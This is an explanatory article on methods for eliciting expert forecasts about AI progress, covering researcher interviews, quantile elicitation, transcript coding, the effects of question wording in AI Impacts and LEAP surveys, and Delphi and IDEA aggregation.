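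Interviewers learn more if they ask open questions before suggesting answers. In Forethought's interviews, participants first named, without prompting, obstacles to faster progress. The interviewer then read out possible ways around a shortage of computing power, such as running experiments without bugs, and skipped any that had already come up. Researchers can then distinguish ideas that participants volunteered from those they merely agreed with.

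Follow-up questions can also push answers in one direction. Whenever a participant named an obstacle, Forethought's script required the interviewer to ask whether abundant AI labour could get around it. The script had no matching question to challenge claims that progress would be fast, which may have raised the estimates.

After a participant made a prediction, Field and colleagues often asked what evidence would change their mind. The answers tie a general outlook to something observable, and organisers can turn them into forecasting questions. Milestones or evidence of this kind came up in 22 of the 25 interviews, most often coding ability. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without an error. Another participant suggested an AI system that could train a sizeable model on its own, even unreliably. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*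 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since built a setup in which an AI agent changes code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change.

After the interview, participants should have a chance to check their quotations, as they did in Field and colleagues' study. Even small edits can change what an expert meant. Owen edited quotations for clarity by removing hesitations, repetitions and modifiers such as "very", but an expert who calls something "very unlikely" probably has a lower probability in mind than one who calls it "unlikely".

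### Drawing out a quantile forecast

None of the three studies asked for full quantile forecasts, so some of their numbers are hard to interpret. One of Forethought's researchers said that a project that had taken eight months would take three or four weeks in the scenario, with a chance of it taking two to seven days. Readers can't tell whether that chance was 5% or 40%.

In 1975, Carl Spetzler and Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein of the Stanford Research Institute published the classic procedure for avoiding this problem. The interviewer first explains why the number matters and looks for any reason the expert might have to slant it. The interviewer and expert then define the quantity so exactly that a clairvoyant could give its value without asking for clarification. The interviewer asks for probabilities only after they have gone over the evidence and assumptions behind the expert's view.

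In an invented example, an expert estimates how many weeks her eight-month project would take in Forethought's scenario. The interviewer first asks for the shortest and longest times it could take, and the expert says two weeks and 20 weeks. The interviewer then asks her to imagine learning that it had taken 30 weeks, and to explain how that could have happened. She realises that the largest training run might fail and have to restart, so she raises her upper limit to 32 weeks. Interviewers start with the extremes because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it, which makes their ranges too narrow.

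Next, the interviewer asks about a value well away from the middle, such as the chance that the project takes more than 17 weeks. If the expert struggles to give a number, the interviewer can show her a disc with a coloured sector and a spinner, and ask whether she would rather win a prize if the project takes more than 17 weeks or if the spinner stops on the colour. The interviewer adjusts the size of the sector until she has no preference. If the colour then covers a tenth of the disc, her probability is 10%. The interviewer plots her answers where she can't see them, so she isn't tempted to make them fit a neat curve.

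The interviewer then finds the median by asking her to bet on whether the project will take more or less than eight weeks. She chooses less. At five weeks she chooses more, and at six she has no preference, so six weeks is her median, or 50% value. The interviewer then asks her to suppose that the project took less than six weeks, and divides that range in the same way. She has no preference at four weeks, which is her 25% value. Dividing the range above six weeks gives a 75% value of 11 weeks. This is consistent with her earlier answer, since she should think the project is less likely to take more than 17 weeks than more than 11.

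Finally, the interviewer checks the figures. The three values divide the possible outcomes into four ranges, and the expert should be equally willing to bet on each. The figures should also fit her reasons. Suppose she gave a 25% chance of finishing in under four weeks, but said earlier that the training runs alone had kept the computers busy for five. The interviewer points out the conflict without suggesting a figure. The expert might reply that smaller runs could replace the large ones, but if she thinks this has less than a one-in-four chance of working, she should raise her 25% value. An hour's interview has time for only a few such forecasts.

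### What the three studies found

Owen asked his eight participants about the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions. Based on how these two described their time, this could automate at least half of their work. Four expected better AI assistants but little full automation, and two expected only a modest effect. One participant thought an AI assistant could raise productivity by 20% to 50% at most, and called even that optimistic.

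Despite this range, all eight expected near-term automation to centre on engineering tasks such as coding and debugging. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the study, concludes that the open question is when AI will automate engineering, not which tasks are relevant.

He also showed participants two tasks that were too hard for the AI systems of the time. One was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version and test the result, and the other was to fix an obscure bug. Six participants said that AI able to do one or both would substantially affect their work. The two pessimists doubted it, because they thought research depended on harder and more open-ended tasks. They may therefore have expected much the same AI abilities as the other participants but thought them less useful, which a survey that collected only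 dates would not have shown.

The table shows how many times faster each researcher Forethought interviewed expected work to go in the scenario. For example, a value of 2.5 means the researcher expected ten years' progress to take four years.

| Researcher | Own past project | Three years' progress | Ten years' progress | Other period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 | 3 (30 years' progress) |
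| 2 | 2 to 10 | – | – | 3.3 (5 years' progress) |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | – | – | 20 (60 years' progress) |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 | – |
| 5 | – | 3 | 5 to 10 | – |

Forethought summarises the overall speed-up as between 2 and 20 times, though one of Researcher 1's answers is lower. Even a 20-fold speed-up is far below the 900-fold increase in labour. Most of the researchers said this was because experiments need time and computing power, however many researchers are available to design them.

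The estimates also differ in how they change over time. Researcher 4 expected a large speed-up that would shrink, while Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow. Based on the interviews, it might shrink if the easy improvements ran out and computing power did not increase, or grow if the extra labour hastened the discovery of a new approach as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

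Some of the differences may come from how the questions were worded. Estimates of the gain from bug-free experiments ranged from 5% to fivefold, and participants stressed that their answers depended on whether "bug" included a well-coded experiment that addressed the wrong question. Forethought found all five participants through its own professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

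In Field and colleagues' study, 20 of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI gets better at coding and then gradually takes over research. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly thought gradual improvements would be enough to complete this path, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Of the 21 participants with a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human researchers.

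Participants suggested several explanations for this divide. People who believe in the technology may be more likely to join AI companies, where they also see rapid progress firsthand. The companies have investors to impress, while academics who discuss runaway progress risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If company researchers are better informed, their estimates deserve more weight in a forecast, but that doesn't follow if they already believed in the technology when they joined. The interviews can't show how much each explanation contributes.

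Doubts about explosive growth appear in 16 of the transcripts, and 20 of the 25 participants considered automated research one of the gravest risks, so at least 11 must have held both views. A poll that divided researchers into believers and sceptics would have misrepresented those participants.

### From transcripts to findings

Field and colleagues' interviews produced between 17 and 25 hours of recordings. To produce a count such as "20 of 25" from interviews, researchers label passages in the transcripts by topic or opinion, which they call coding. In inductive coding, the analyst reads the transcripts first, creates a label when an idea recurs, and then groups related labels into themes. For example, Field and colleagues created a label for the argument that companies would keep their best research systems to themselves to preserve a competitive advantage, and applied it to 12 transcripts.

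Counts of the transcripts in which a view appears are easy to misread. Concern about concentrated power appears in six transcripts, but the other 19 participants may have shared it without the subject coming up. A question can also raise a count by suggesting an answer. The view that automated research would amplify other AI risks appears in 18 transcripts, but the interviewer had asked participants whether they saw such research "significantly amplifying other risks".

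Analysts can also disagree about what a participant meant. The usual check is for a second person to code the same transcripts without seeing the first person's labels, and then to measure how often the two agree. Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two coders each decide that 20 of 25 participants are worried, and agree on 21 of the 25. That is 84% agreement, but coders who applied their labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement statistic, corrects for this:

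κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no more than chance, so these coders are only halfway there.

Field and colleagues acknowledge that one author developed the codes alone and that they did not calculate agreement. That author also took part in the interviews, so his expectations could have influenced the follow-up questions and the codes.

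The team used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to assign the categories in their charts. Claude read each transcript in a separate session, so its reading of one could not affect the next. In the published example prompt, Claude had to decide whether the participant expected AI companies to release research-capable models or keep them internal, using the categories "internal", "public", "uncertain" and "no clear position". It also had to quote the relevant passages and note whether the participant had stated the view or only implied it. This makes its decisions easy to audit, but the team would need to compare a sample of its labels with a person's to know how accurate Claude was.

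The prompt given to Claude also included the kind of organisation the participant worked for. A coder who expects people at AI companies to be confident about progress may interpret an ambiguous remark as confident. If the prompts for the other charts included the same information, this bias could have exaggerated the divide between companies and universities.

The results also depend on how coders treat qualified answers. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of 25 people expected companies increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use. The corresponding chart shows 20 people with a clear view, of whom only ten are in the "internal" category, six gave conditional answers, and four expected public release. Counting the conditional answers as "internal" would raise the ten to 16, close to the abstract's 17.

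### How much 5 to 25 interviews can show

A small set of interviews can reveal the reasons behind experts' forecasts and the mechanisms they have in mind. Suppose one researcher in five holds a certain view and would mention it in an interview. If the organiser chooses *n* participants at random, the chance of hearing it at least once is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 67% for five interviews, 83% for eight and over 99% for 25. Forethought could easily have missed a fairly common argument, while Field and colleagues probably heard most such arguments.

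Estimating how common a view is takes many more interviews. Even if the 25 participants were a random sample, a view held by 20 of them would have a true share of about 61% to 91% (a 95% interval). For six of Owen's eight, the range would be about 41% to 93%. There is even less evidence for the comparison between companies and universities, which rests mainly on seven current employees of leading AI companies and nine academics.

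The real uncertainty is greater because none of the samples was random. Field and colleagues recruited ten of their participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations, and some of the rest had published on self-improving AI. Only about one in seven of the people they invited took part, so nonresponse bias is also likely. They do not claim to have found a consensus among AI researchers.

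Field writes that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have since signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". The concern clearly extends well beyond his 25 participants, but we can't tell from the number of signatures what share of employees agree, because nobody knows how many considered signing and chose not to.

### Surveys of staff inside AI companies

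AI companies can question their own researchers far more easily than outsiders can. Anthropic, for example, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude in their daily work. It recruited them through internal channels and by approaching employees directly.

In February 2026 Anthropic used a much smaller survey to help judge whether its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was dangerous. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on 16 staff members' answers. The standard was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, or could do so within three months after modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do this and that the risk from automated research was therefore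 very low.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report and judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. It added that it had found in earlier research that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys were difficult to get. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who objected that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first, and that colleagues and professional pressure could have influenced the answers. If two of 16 people change their minds, the result moves by 12.5 percentage points.

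Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed people on how much AI increased the value of their work. Respondents put the increase at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people's sense of their productivity had differed from measurements. METR looked at some respondents' public work and tentatively concluded that the highest estimates were too high.

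Anthropic's published assessments now put less emphasis on staff surveys. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview had a section for internal survey results. The autonomy section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, instead lists a benchmark, measures of how much AI speeds up the company's research, the trend in the models' general capability, and outside testing. It also describes specific ways the model falls short of human researchers.

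These measures don't rule out disagreement. Anthropic judged in November that using Mythos 5.2 internally had not doubled the pace of its AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi replied that the company couldn't be confident of this. The post cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28.

Field would like CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, to run a permanent programme of anonymous interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Officials could then learn what those researchers expect without relying on their employers' public statements. The programme would have to protect participants whom colleagues might recognise from a single technical detail, and anyone interviewed could still decline questions about unreleased models.

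## How question wording changes the estimate

In written surveys, which have no interviewer to catch misunderstandings, small differences in wording have moved AI forecasts by decades.

### From a vague capability to an answerable question

Nobody could score forecasts for the question "When will AI be able to do a software engineer's job?", because people could disagree about whether a given AI system qualified. To make the question answerable, organisers specify which system or test counts, what threshold it must reach, by what date, and who will judge.

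In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR's measurements on its set of timed tasks can settle the answer. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028.

The same survey's question about AGI was much broader. To qualify, a system had to be on the market and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of their occupation on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. No test measures all of this, so the institute had the panel judge whether a system qualified.

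The exact thresholds in such definitions are partly arbitrary, but they affect which systems qualify. One question in LEAP's first survey counted a capability only if it cost no more than a suitable professional's pay for the same time. A system that cost three times as much as a professional could therefore meet the AGI definition but not the first survey's.

Organisers also need a plan for missing data. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The institute will take the answer from company reports if they contain the figures, and otherwise will consult at least three specialists from outside the panel. No official figure existed even for the present, so the team estimated the current share at 0.27% by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 daily rides by a total of 13.6 million. Organisers can test a question by working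 out its present value, because if they can't do that today, they will probably struggle in 2030 too.

Some thresholds require a judgement no matter what data is available. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. If humans report a solution with AI help, five specialists will vote on whether the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". To judge the last condition, they must imagine what mathematicians would have done without the AI, and they could easily disagree about that. The question also relies on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, to report a solution, so a correct proof completed shortly before a deadline might not be reported in time to count.

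### Precision against relevance

Organisers often make a question easier to judge by asking about something slightly different from what they want to know. For example, LEAP's question about the share of American electricity used for AI counts all the electricity that AI-specialised servers consume, because it is hard to find out what each server in a data centre is doing. The count therefore includes electricity used for a weather simulation on one of these servers and leaves out electricity used for an AI program on an ordinary server.

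LEAP similarly treats a drug as AI-discovered if the company's account of the discovery mentions at least one significant use of AI. If AI becomes a routine laboratory tool, the share of drugs counted as AI-discovered could approach 100% even if human chemists still have most of the ideas.

Organisers sometimes decide that the measurable quantity is too far from the one they care about. Earlier researchers often compared AI models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anyone with access to a model can calculate its perplexity, but METR (2025) explains that this measure misses improvements from later stages of training, such as those behind reasoning models. METR and the institute's pilot survey therefore relied on an imagined panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. This is closer to what the organisers want to measure, but two participants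 can imagine panels that reach different verdicts.

### From a benchmark result to a real-world risk

Researchers can also keep the precise test and ask experts what its results mean for the real world. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 computer-security puzzles that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The researchers chose five puzzles relevant to writing malicious software, with solving times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

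Cybersecurity experts considered a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large American company's systems and now had to create and install malware. The organisers told them the group would have a 25% chance of success without AI. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest the group's AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read the materials and answer, five to discuss their answers in one of two groups, and two and a half to revise them.

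The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI models of 2024, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures come from very few people. Nine experts attended, but two left after an hour and the organisers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question, which left five people for the harder puzzles.

The two groups interpreted the same benchmark results differently. For the puzzle that took humans 42 minutes, the revised estimates averaged 41.5% in one group and just under 28% in the other. Both started from 25%, so the first group's increase was about six times as large. Its members argued that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The other group replied that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use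 such a model well. More precise scores would not resolve this disagreement, because both groups already had the same scores.

Some individual answers also suggest that the question didn't work as intended. Two experts gave a lower chance of success for the puzzle that takes 123 minutes to solve than for the 42-minute one. If solving time ranks the puzzles correctly, a model that can solve the longer one should be at least as useful. One of these experts explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious but needed less creativity. The organisers meant each puzzle to represent a level of ability, but this expert judged how useful the particular puzzle was.

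The experts also asked about details missing from the question, including how strong the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle consistently or only once in several attempts. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with slightly different assumptions. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

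More detailed scenarios and more time would help with these problems, but they add to the experts' work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar approach for whole risk models. These models often have tens of uncertain quantities, each needing an estimate at five levels of AI ability. With 20 quantities, an expert would make 100 estimates in each of two rounds. The method therefore lets experts work separately over a longer period instead of in a two-hour workshop.

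### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The best-known evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run a large survey of AI researchers several times since 2016. It gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports results from the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Two of the questions were about when machines will outperform humans at everything. One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every occupation. Both asked respondents to consider what would be feasible, even if nobody had adopted it.

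| Question | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every or nearly every occupation. The gap was larger in the 2022 survey, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

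Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have ignored the instruction and estimated when employers would actually replace people. Only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

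The 69-year gap therefore reflects the combined effect of the word "occupations", the missing assumption and the preceding questions. AI Impacts would have to change one at a time to separate their effects. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not to treat either date as what AI researchers believe.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that the tasks result, which gives the earlier date, had been reported far more widely than the occupations result. He proposes a single estimate that combines both and gives a 50% chance by 2073. This prevents people from quoting whichever date they prefer, but it averages answers to questions that respondents seem to have understood differently, so 2073 may not represent many people's view.

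### "By what year?" and "how likely by then?"

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. In the fixed-probability version, respondents gave the number of years until an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-year version, they gave the probability that it would happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each respondent got one version for the whole survey. Someone with a settled view should give compatible answers to both, since "50% likely within 20 years" means the same thing whether the survey supplies the probability or the number of years.

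The table shows the median answers from Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 data.

| | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: chance within each period |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 5, 20, 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70, 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For all tasks, the median answer was a 50% chance in 20 years when the survey gave a probability and asked for the number of years, but 40 years when it gave the number of years and asked for the probability. Grace and colleagues also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, which gave 17 and 34 years respectively.

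The effect also appeared for individual occupations. When respondents were asked how likely it was that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when others were asked in what year this would become 50% likely, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that asking for a year implies that the event will happen eventually. A respondent who doubts this has no natural way to say so. A few seem to have typed enormous numbers instead, since the mean answer for when all occupations would be 50% likely to be automatable was about 784,000 years, against a median of 70. LEAP's AGI question avoids this problem by asking separately whether the event will happen and when. Fixed-year questions may have the opposite fault, because a list that includes 40 or 50 years may suggest that such long waits are normal and lead people to spread their probability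 over the whole period.

Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight. Averaging is a sensible compromise, but the truth may not lie between the two. Comparing surveys only when their questions match is a more useful precaution. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. This shift is much smaller than the gap between tasks and occupations, but it probably reflects a real change of opinion because AI Impacts kept the wording almost identical.

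AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In *FAQ*, a late-2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace still describes those results as coming soon.

Some changes of wording have only small effects. In 2023 AI Impacts asked three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was 5% for the general version, 5% for a version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for a version in which the cause was humans' inability to control AI. The last figure is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability should be no higher than that of the general version. Naming a specific cause may have made the event easier to imagine.

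### LEAP's "rapid progress" question

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI systems can surpass the best human minds, compress years of research into days, weeks or months, and write prize-winning novels. The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

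A percentage of panellists differs from a probability. The blogger titotal showed this with an imaginary expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. Her answer depends on which of three questions she thinks she is answering.

If the question is how likely rapid progress is, she says 23%.

If it is how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer, she must allow for mistakes. Suppose she thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The total probability is

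0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.361, or about 36%.

If it is what percentage of panellists will choose "rapid", she has to predict a vote. Suppose the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 would choose it otherwise. The number she should expect on average is

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.28,

which is about 37% of 57. This is the best answer under LEAP's squared-error scoring. (titotal's post gives 20 panellists and 35%, which is slightly too low.) If the penalty were instead proportional to the size of the error, she should give the median outcome, which is 13 panellists, or 23%. That happens to match her belief, but only by coincidence. Her best answer would still be 13 if she thought rapid progress had a 5% chance or a 45% chance.

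Readers cannot tell from the published figure how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, because LEAP's survey did not collect their assumptions about the vote. An expert who made the assumptions in the example and answered 23% to the question LEAP asked would have to believe that rapid progress had only about a 0.3% chance. An expert who expected the panel to be unanimous and always right would give the same answer if she believed the chance was 23%.

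The institute's main defence was that it wanted to score the forecasts, and a vote gives a definite result even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario occurred. Ezra Karger, one of LEAP's authors, added that the question separates an expert's own opinion from the group's. A panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict accurately what the others will say. He also pointed out that the report supported each of its five main findings with several pieces of evidence, so this question had little effect on them.

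A vote makes the forecast scorable but doesn't reveal the forecaster's own opinion. titotal gives the example of two people who both answer 50%. One thinks that rapid progress is as likely as not and that the panel will recognise it, while the other thinks the panellists will answer at random whatever happens. The method works well if everyone is sure to agree about the outcome. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, asks readers to imagine forecasting what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The vote would be close to 0% or 100%, so the average result an expert expects would match the probability they give to an eruption. But organisers could then ask about the eruption directly. They need a vote mainly when the outcome is unclear, which is when the share of votes and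 the probability differ most.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but respondents may have thought they were answering a different one. The question and its scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end that the question was about a vote. At least one superforecaster later said he had misread it.

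titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then for the probability that each will be the panel's most common choice, and perhaps also for the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid. The institute could not score the first answer, but it could score the others and would know what its experts believe. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI goes part of the way, because it asks for the probability that most of the panel will agree and not for the size of the vote.

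### Was the slowest scenario already ambitious?

Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a three-minute song as good as a major label's, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard considered this much progress very unlikely by the end of 2030, and noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress. Labelling this one "slow" may also have encouraged them to treat it as the minimum.

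One LEAP author replied that respondents only had to choose the scenario that matched best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. They added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that LEAP asks many other kinds of question. Some panellists had the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already happened.

Later evidence supports the institute on software. In May 2026 METR measured an 80% time horizon of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A model at that level would probably complete at least about half of METR's eight-hour tasks, though freelance jobs are usually messier. So the software part of the slow scenario had nearly come true more than four years early. This doesn't show whether the question influenced people's answers in 2025. To test this, LEAP could have given half of its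 panel a version in which the slowest scenario was near-stagnation. A lower average answer for "rapid" in that half would mean the original options had probably pushed the answer up.

The scenarios also combine abilities that may develop at different speeds. If software advances rapidly and robots slowly, two panellists in 2030 could agree on every fact and still choose different scenarios because one gives more weight to robots. LEAP told respondents to choose the best match overall but gave no rule for weighing one ability against another.

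The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to use scenarios of AI progress. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a later survey that asked people to assume a scenario and estimate the chance of various harms. If respondents imagine different worlds from the same scenario, their risk estimates will differ even if they agree about how dangerous each world would be.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

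The largest known effect of this kind comes from the institute's experiment on members of the public, published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

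The experiment changed both the answer format and whether people saw examples, so it cannot separate their effects. A percentage box may discourage answers below 1%, while the examples may lead people to think that extinction should be rarer than a lightning death. A better design would use four groups to test each format with and without the examples.

Grace doubts that this effect explains the 5% medians in the AI Impacts surveys. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would probably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She had seen the effect reported only once, and it isn't clear that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate. AI researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI have had more time to notice that an answer was far too high, but their estimates are similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who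 haven't.

These are good reasons not to assume that AI researchers would behave like the people in the experiment, but only repeating it with researchers would show whether they do. The effect probably matters less for most forecasts of AI capabilities, because an expert who thinks a milestone has a 40% chance can easily say so in either format. It could matter a great deal for questions about rare disasters, where an organiser needs to know whether an expert means one in a hundred or one in a million.

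### Testing a question before use

Organisers can find many of these problems with a small pilot.

1. **Write the headline first.** Draft the sentence you hope to publish, such as "experts see a 23% chance of rapid progress", and check that the question asks for exactly that.
2. **Try to answer it for today.** Use the sources named in the resolution criteria to work out the present value. If they don't provide one, change the question or name a judge.
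3. **Judge some invented futures.** Describe several possible outcomes, including awkward ones, and have two people decide separately how the question would resolve. If they disagree, the criteria need more detail.
4. **Listen to people answer.** AI Impacts asks test respondents to talk through what they think each question means as they answer it. Ask them afterwards whether they gave a probability, a share of people or a date.
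5. **Check the range of options.** Include a future in which little changes, and let people say that something has already happened or never will.
6. **Randomise what shouldn't matter.** Give different people different wordings, answer formats and question orders. Change one feature at a time, and publish the results for every version.
7. **Look for impossible patterns.** A more capable AI model shouldn't be less useful to a criminal, and a specific cause of disaster shouldn't be likelier than all causes together. Too many answers of exactly 0% or 100% are another warning. Grace and colleagues found this when they asked how much less AI would have progressed with half the funding or computing improvements, and suspected that some people had misunderstood.
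8. **Repeat the question after long background text.** Respondents who have just read three pages of scenarios may no longer remember what they have to estimate.

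## Seeking consensus by discussion and by arithmetic

Experts give different answers even to a clear question. Suppose four of them put the chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by 2030 at 2%, 10%, 20% and 60%. If a policymaker needs one figure, the experts can talk until they agree, or the organisers can combine the numbers with a formula. Baret and colleagues call these behavioural and mathematical aggregation, and many procedures use both. Discussion suits a small group of experts with varied backgrounds answering complicated questions. A formula is more practical with hundreds of experts or a long list of questions.

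### Delphi

In a Delphi study, a method RAND developed, experts answer alone and anonymously. A facilitator then sends them a summary of the panel's answers and reasons, and they may revise their own answers. An expert who said 60% would learn that the panel's median is 15% and read the arguments for lower figures, without knowing which arguments came from a famous professor.

The organisers repeat this until they reach a stopping point, which they should choose in advance. They may stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the answers agree closely enough, or when people stop changing their answers. If the study continues until there is agreement, the expert at 60% has a reason to give in that is unrelated to AI.

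*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 AI experts in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further precautions. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, not how far apart the experts were. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different harms in mind, an ambiguity that three rounds of feedback don't necessarily remove.

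Delphi's record on accuracy is mixed. Basu and Schroeder reported a case in 1977 in which a Delphi panel's forecast of a new product's sales over two years was wrong by only 3% to 4%, compared with 10% to 15% for quantitative methods and about 20% for ordinary unstructured forecasts. But a company's staff know a lot about its customers, and they soon find out whether their forecasts were right. When a panel is badly informed, repeated rounds may make its members more confident without making them more accurate.

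Some researchers now use language models as the panel. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but had a positive bias, and it proposes a stricter way to evaluate such panels. Ten copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who learned about the subject separately.

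### IDEA

The IDEA protocol keeps Delphi's private answers but adds a conversation. The name stands for its four steps.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the same background material and makes a first estimate alone, with reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's estimates and talk about them. The facilitator concentrates on the points where they disagree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately makes a second estimate, which may be the same as the first.
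4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

The process stops after the second estimate, whether or not the experts agree. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* specifies that nobody has to change their mind.

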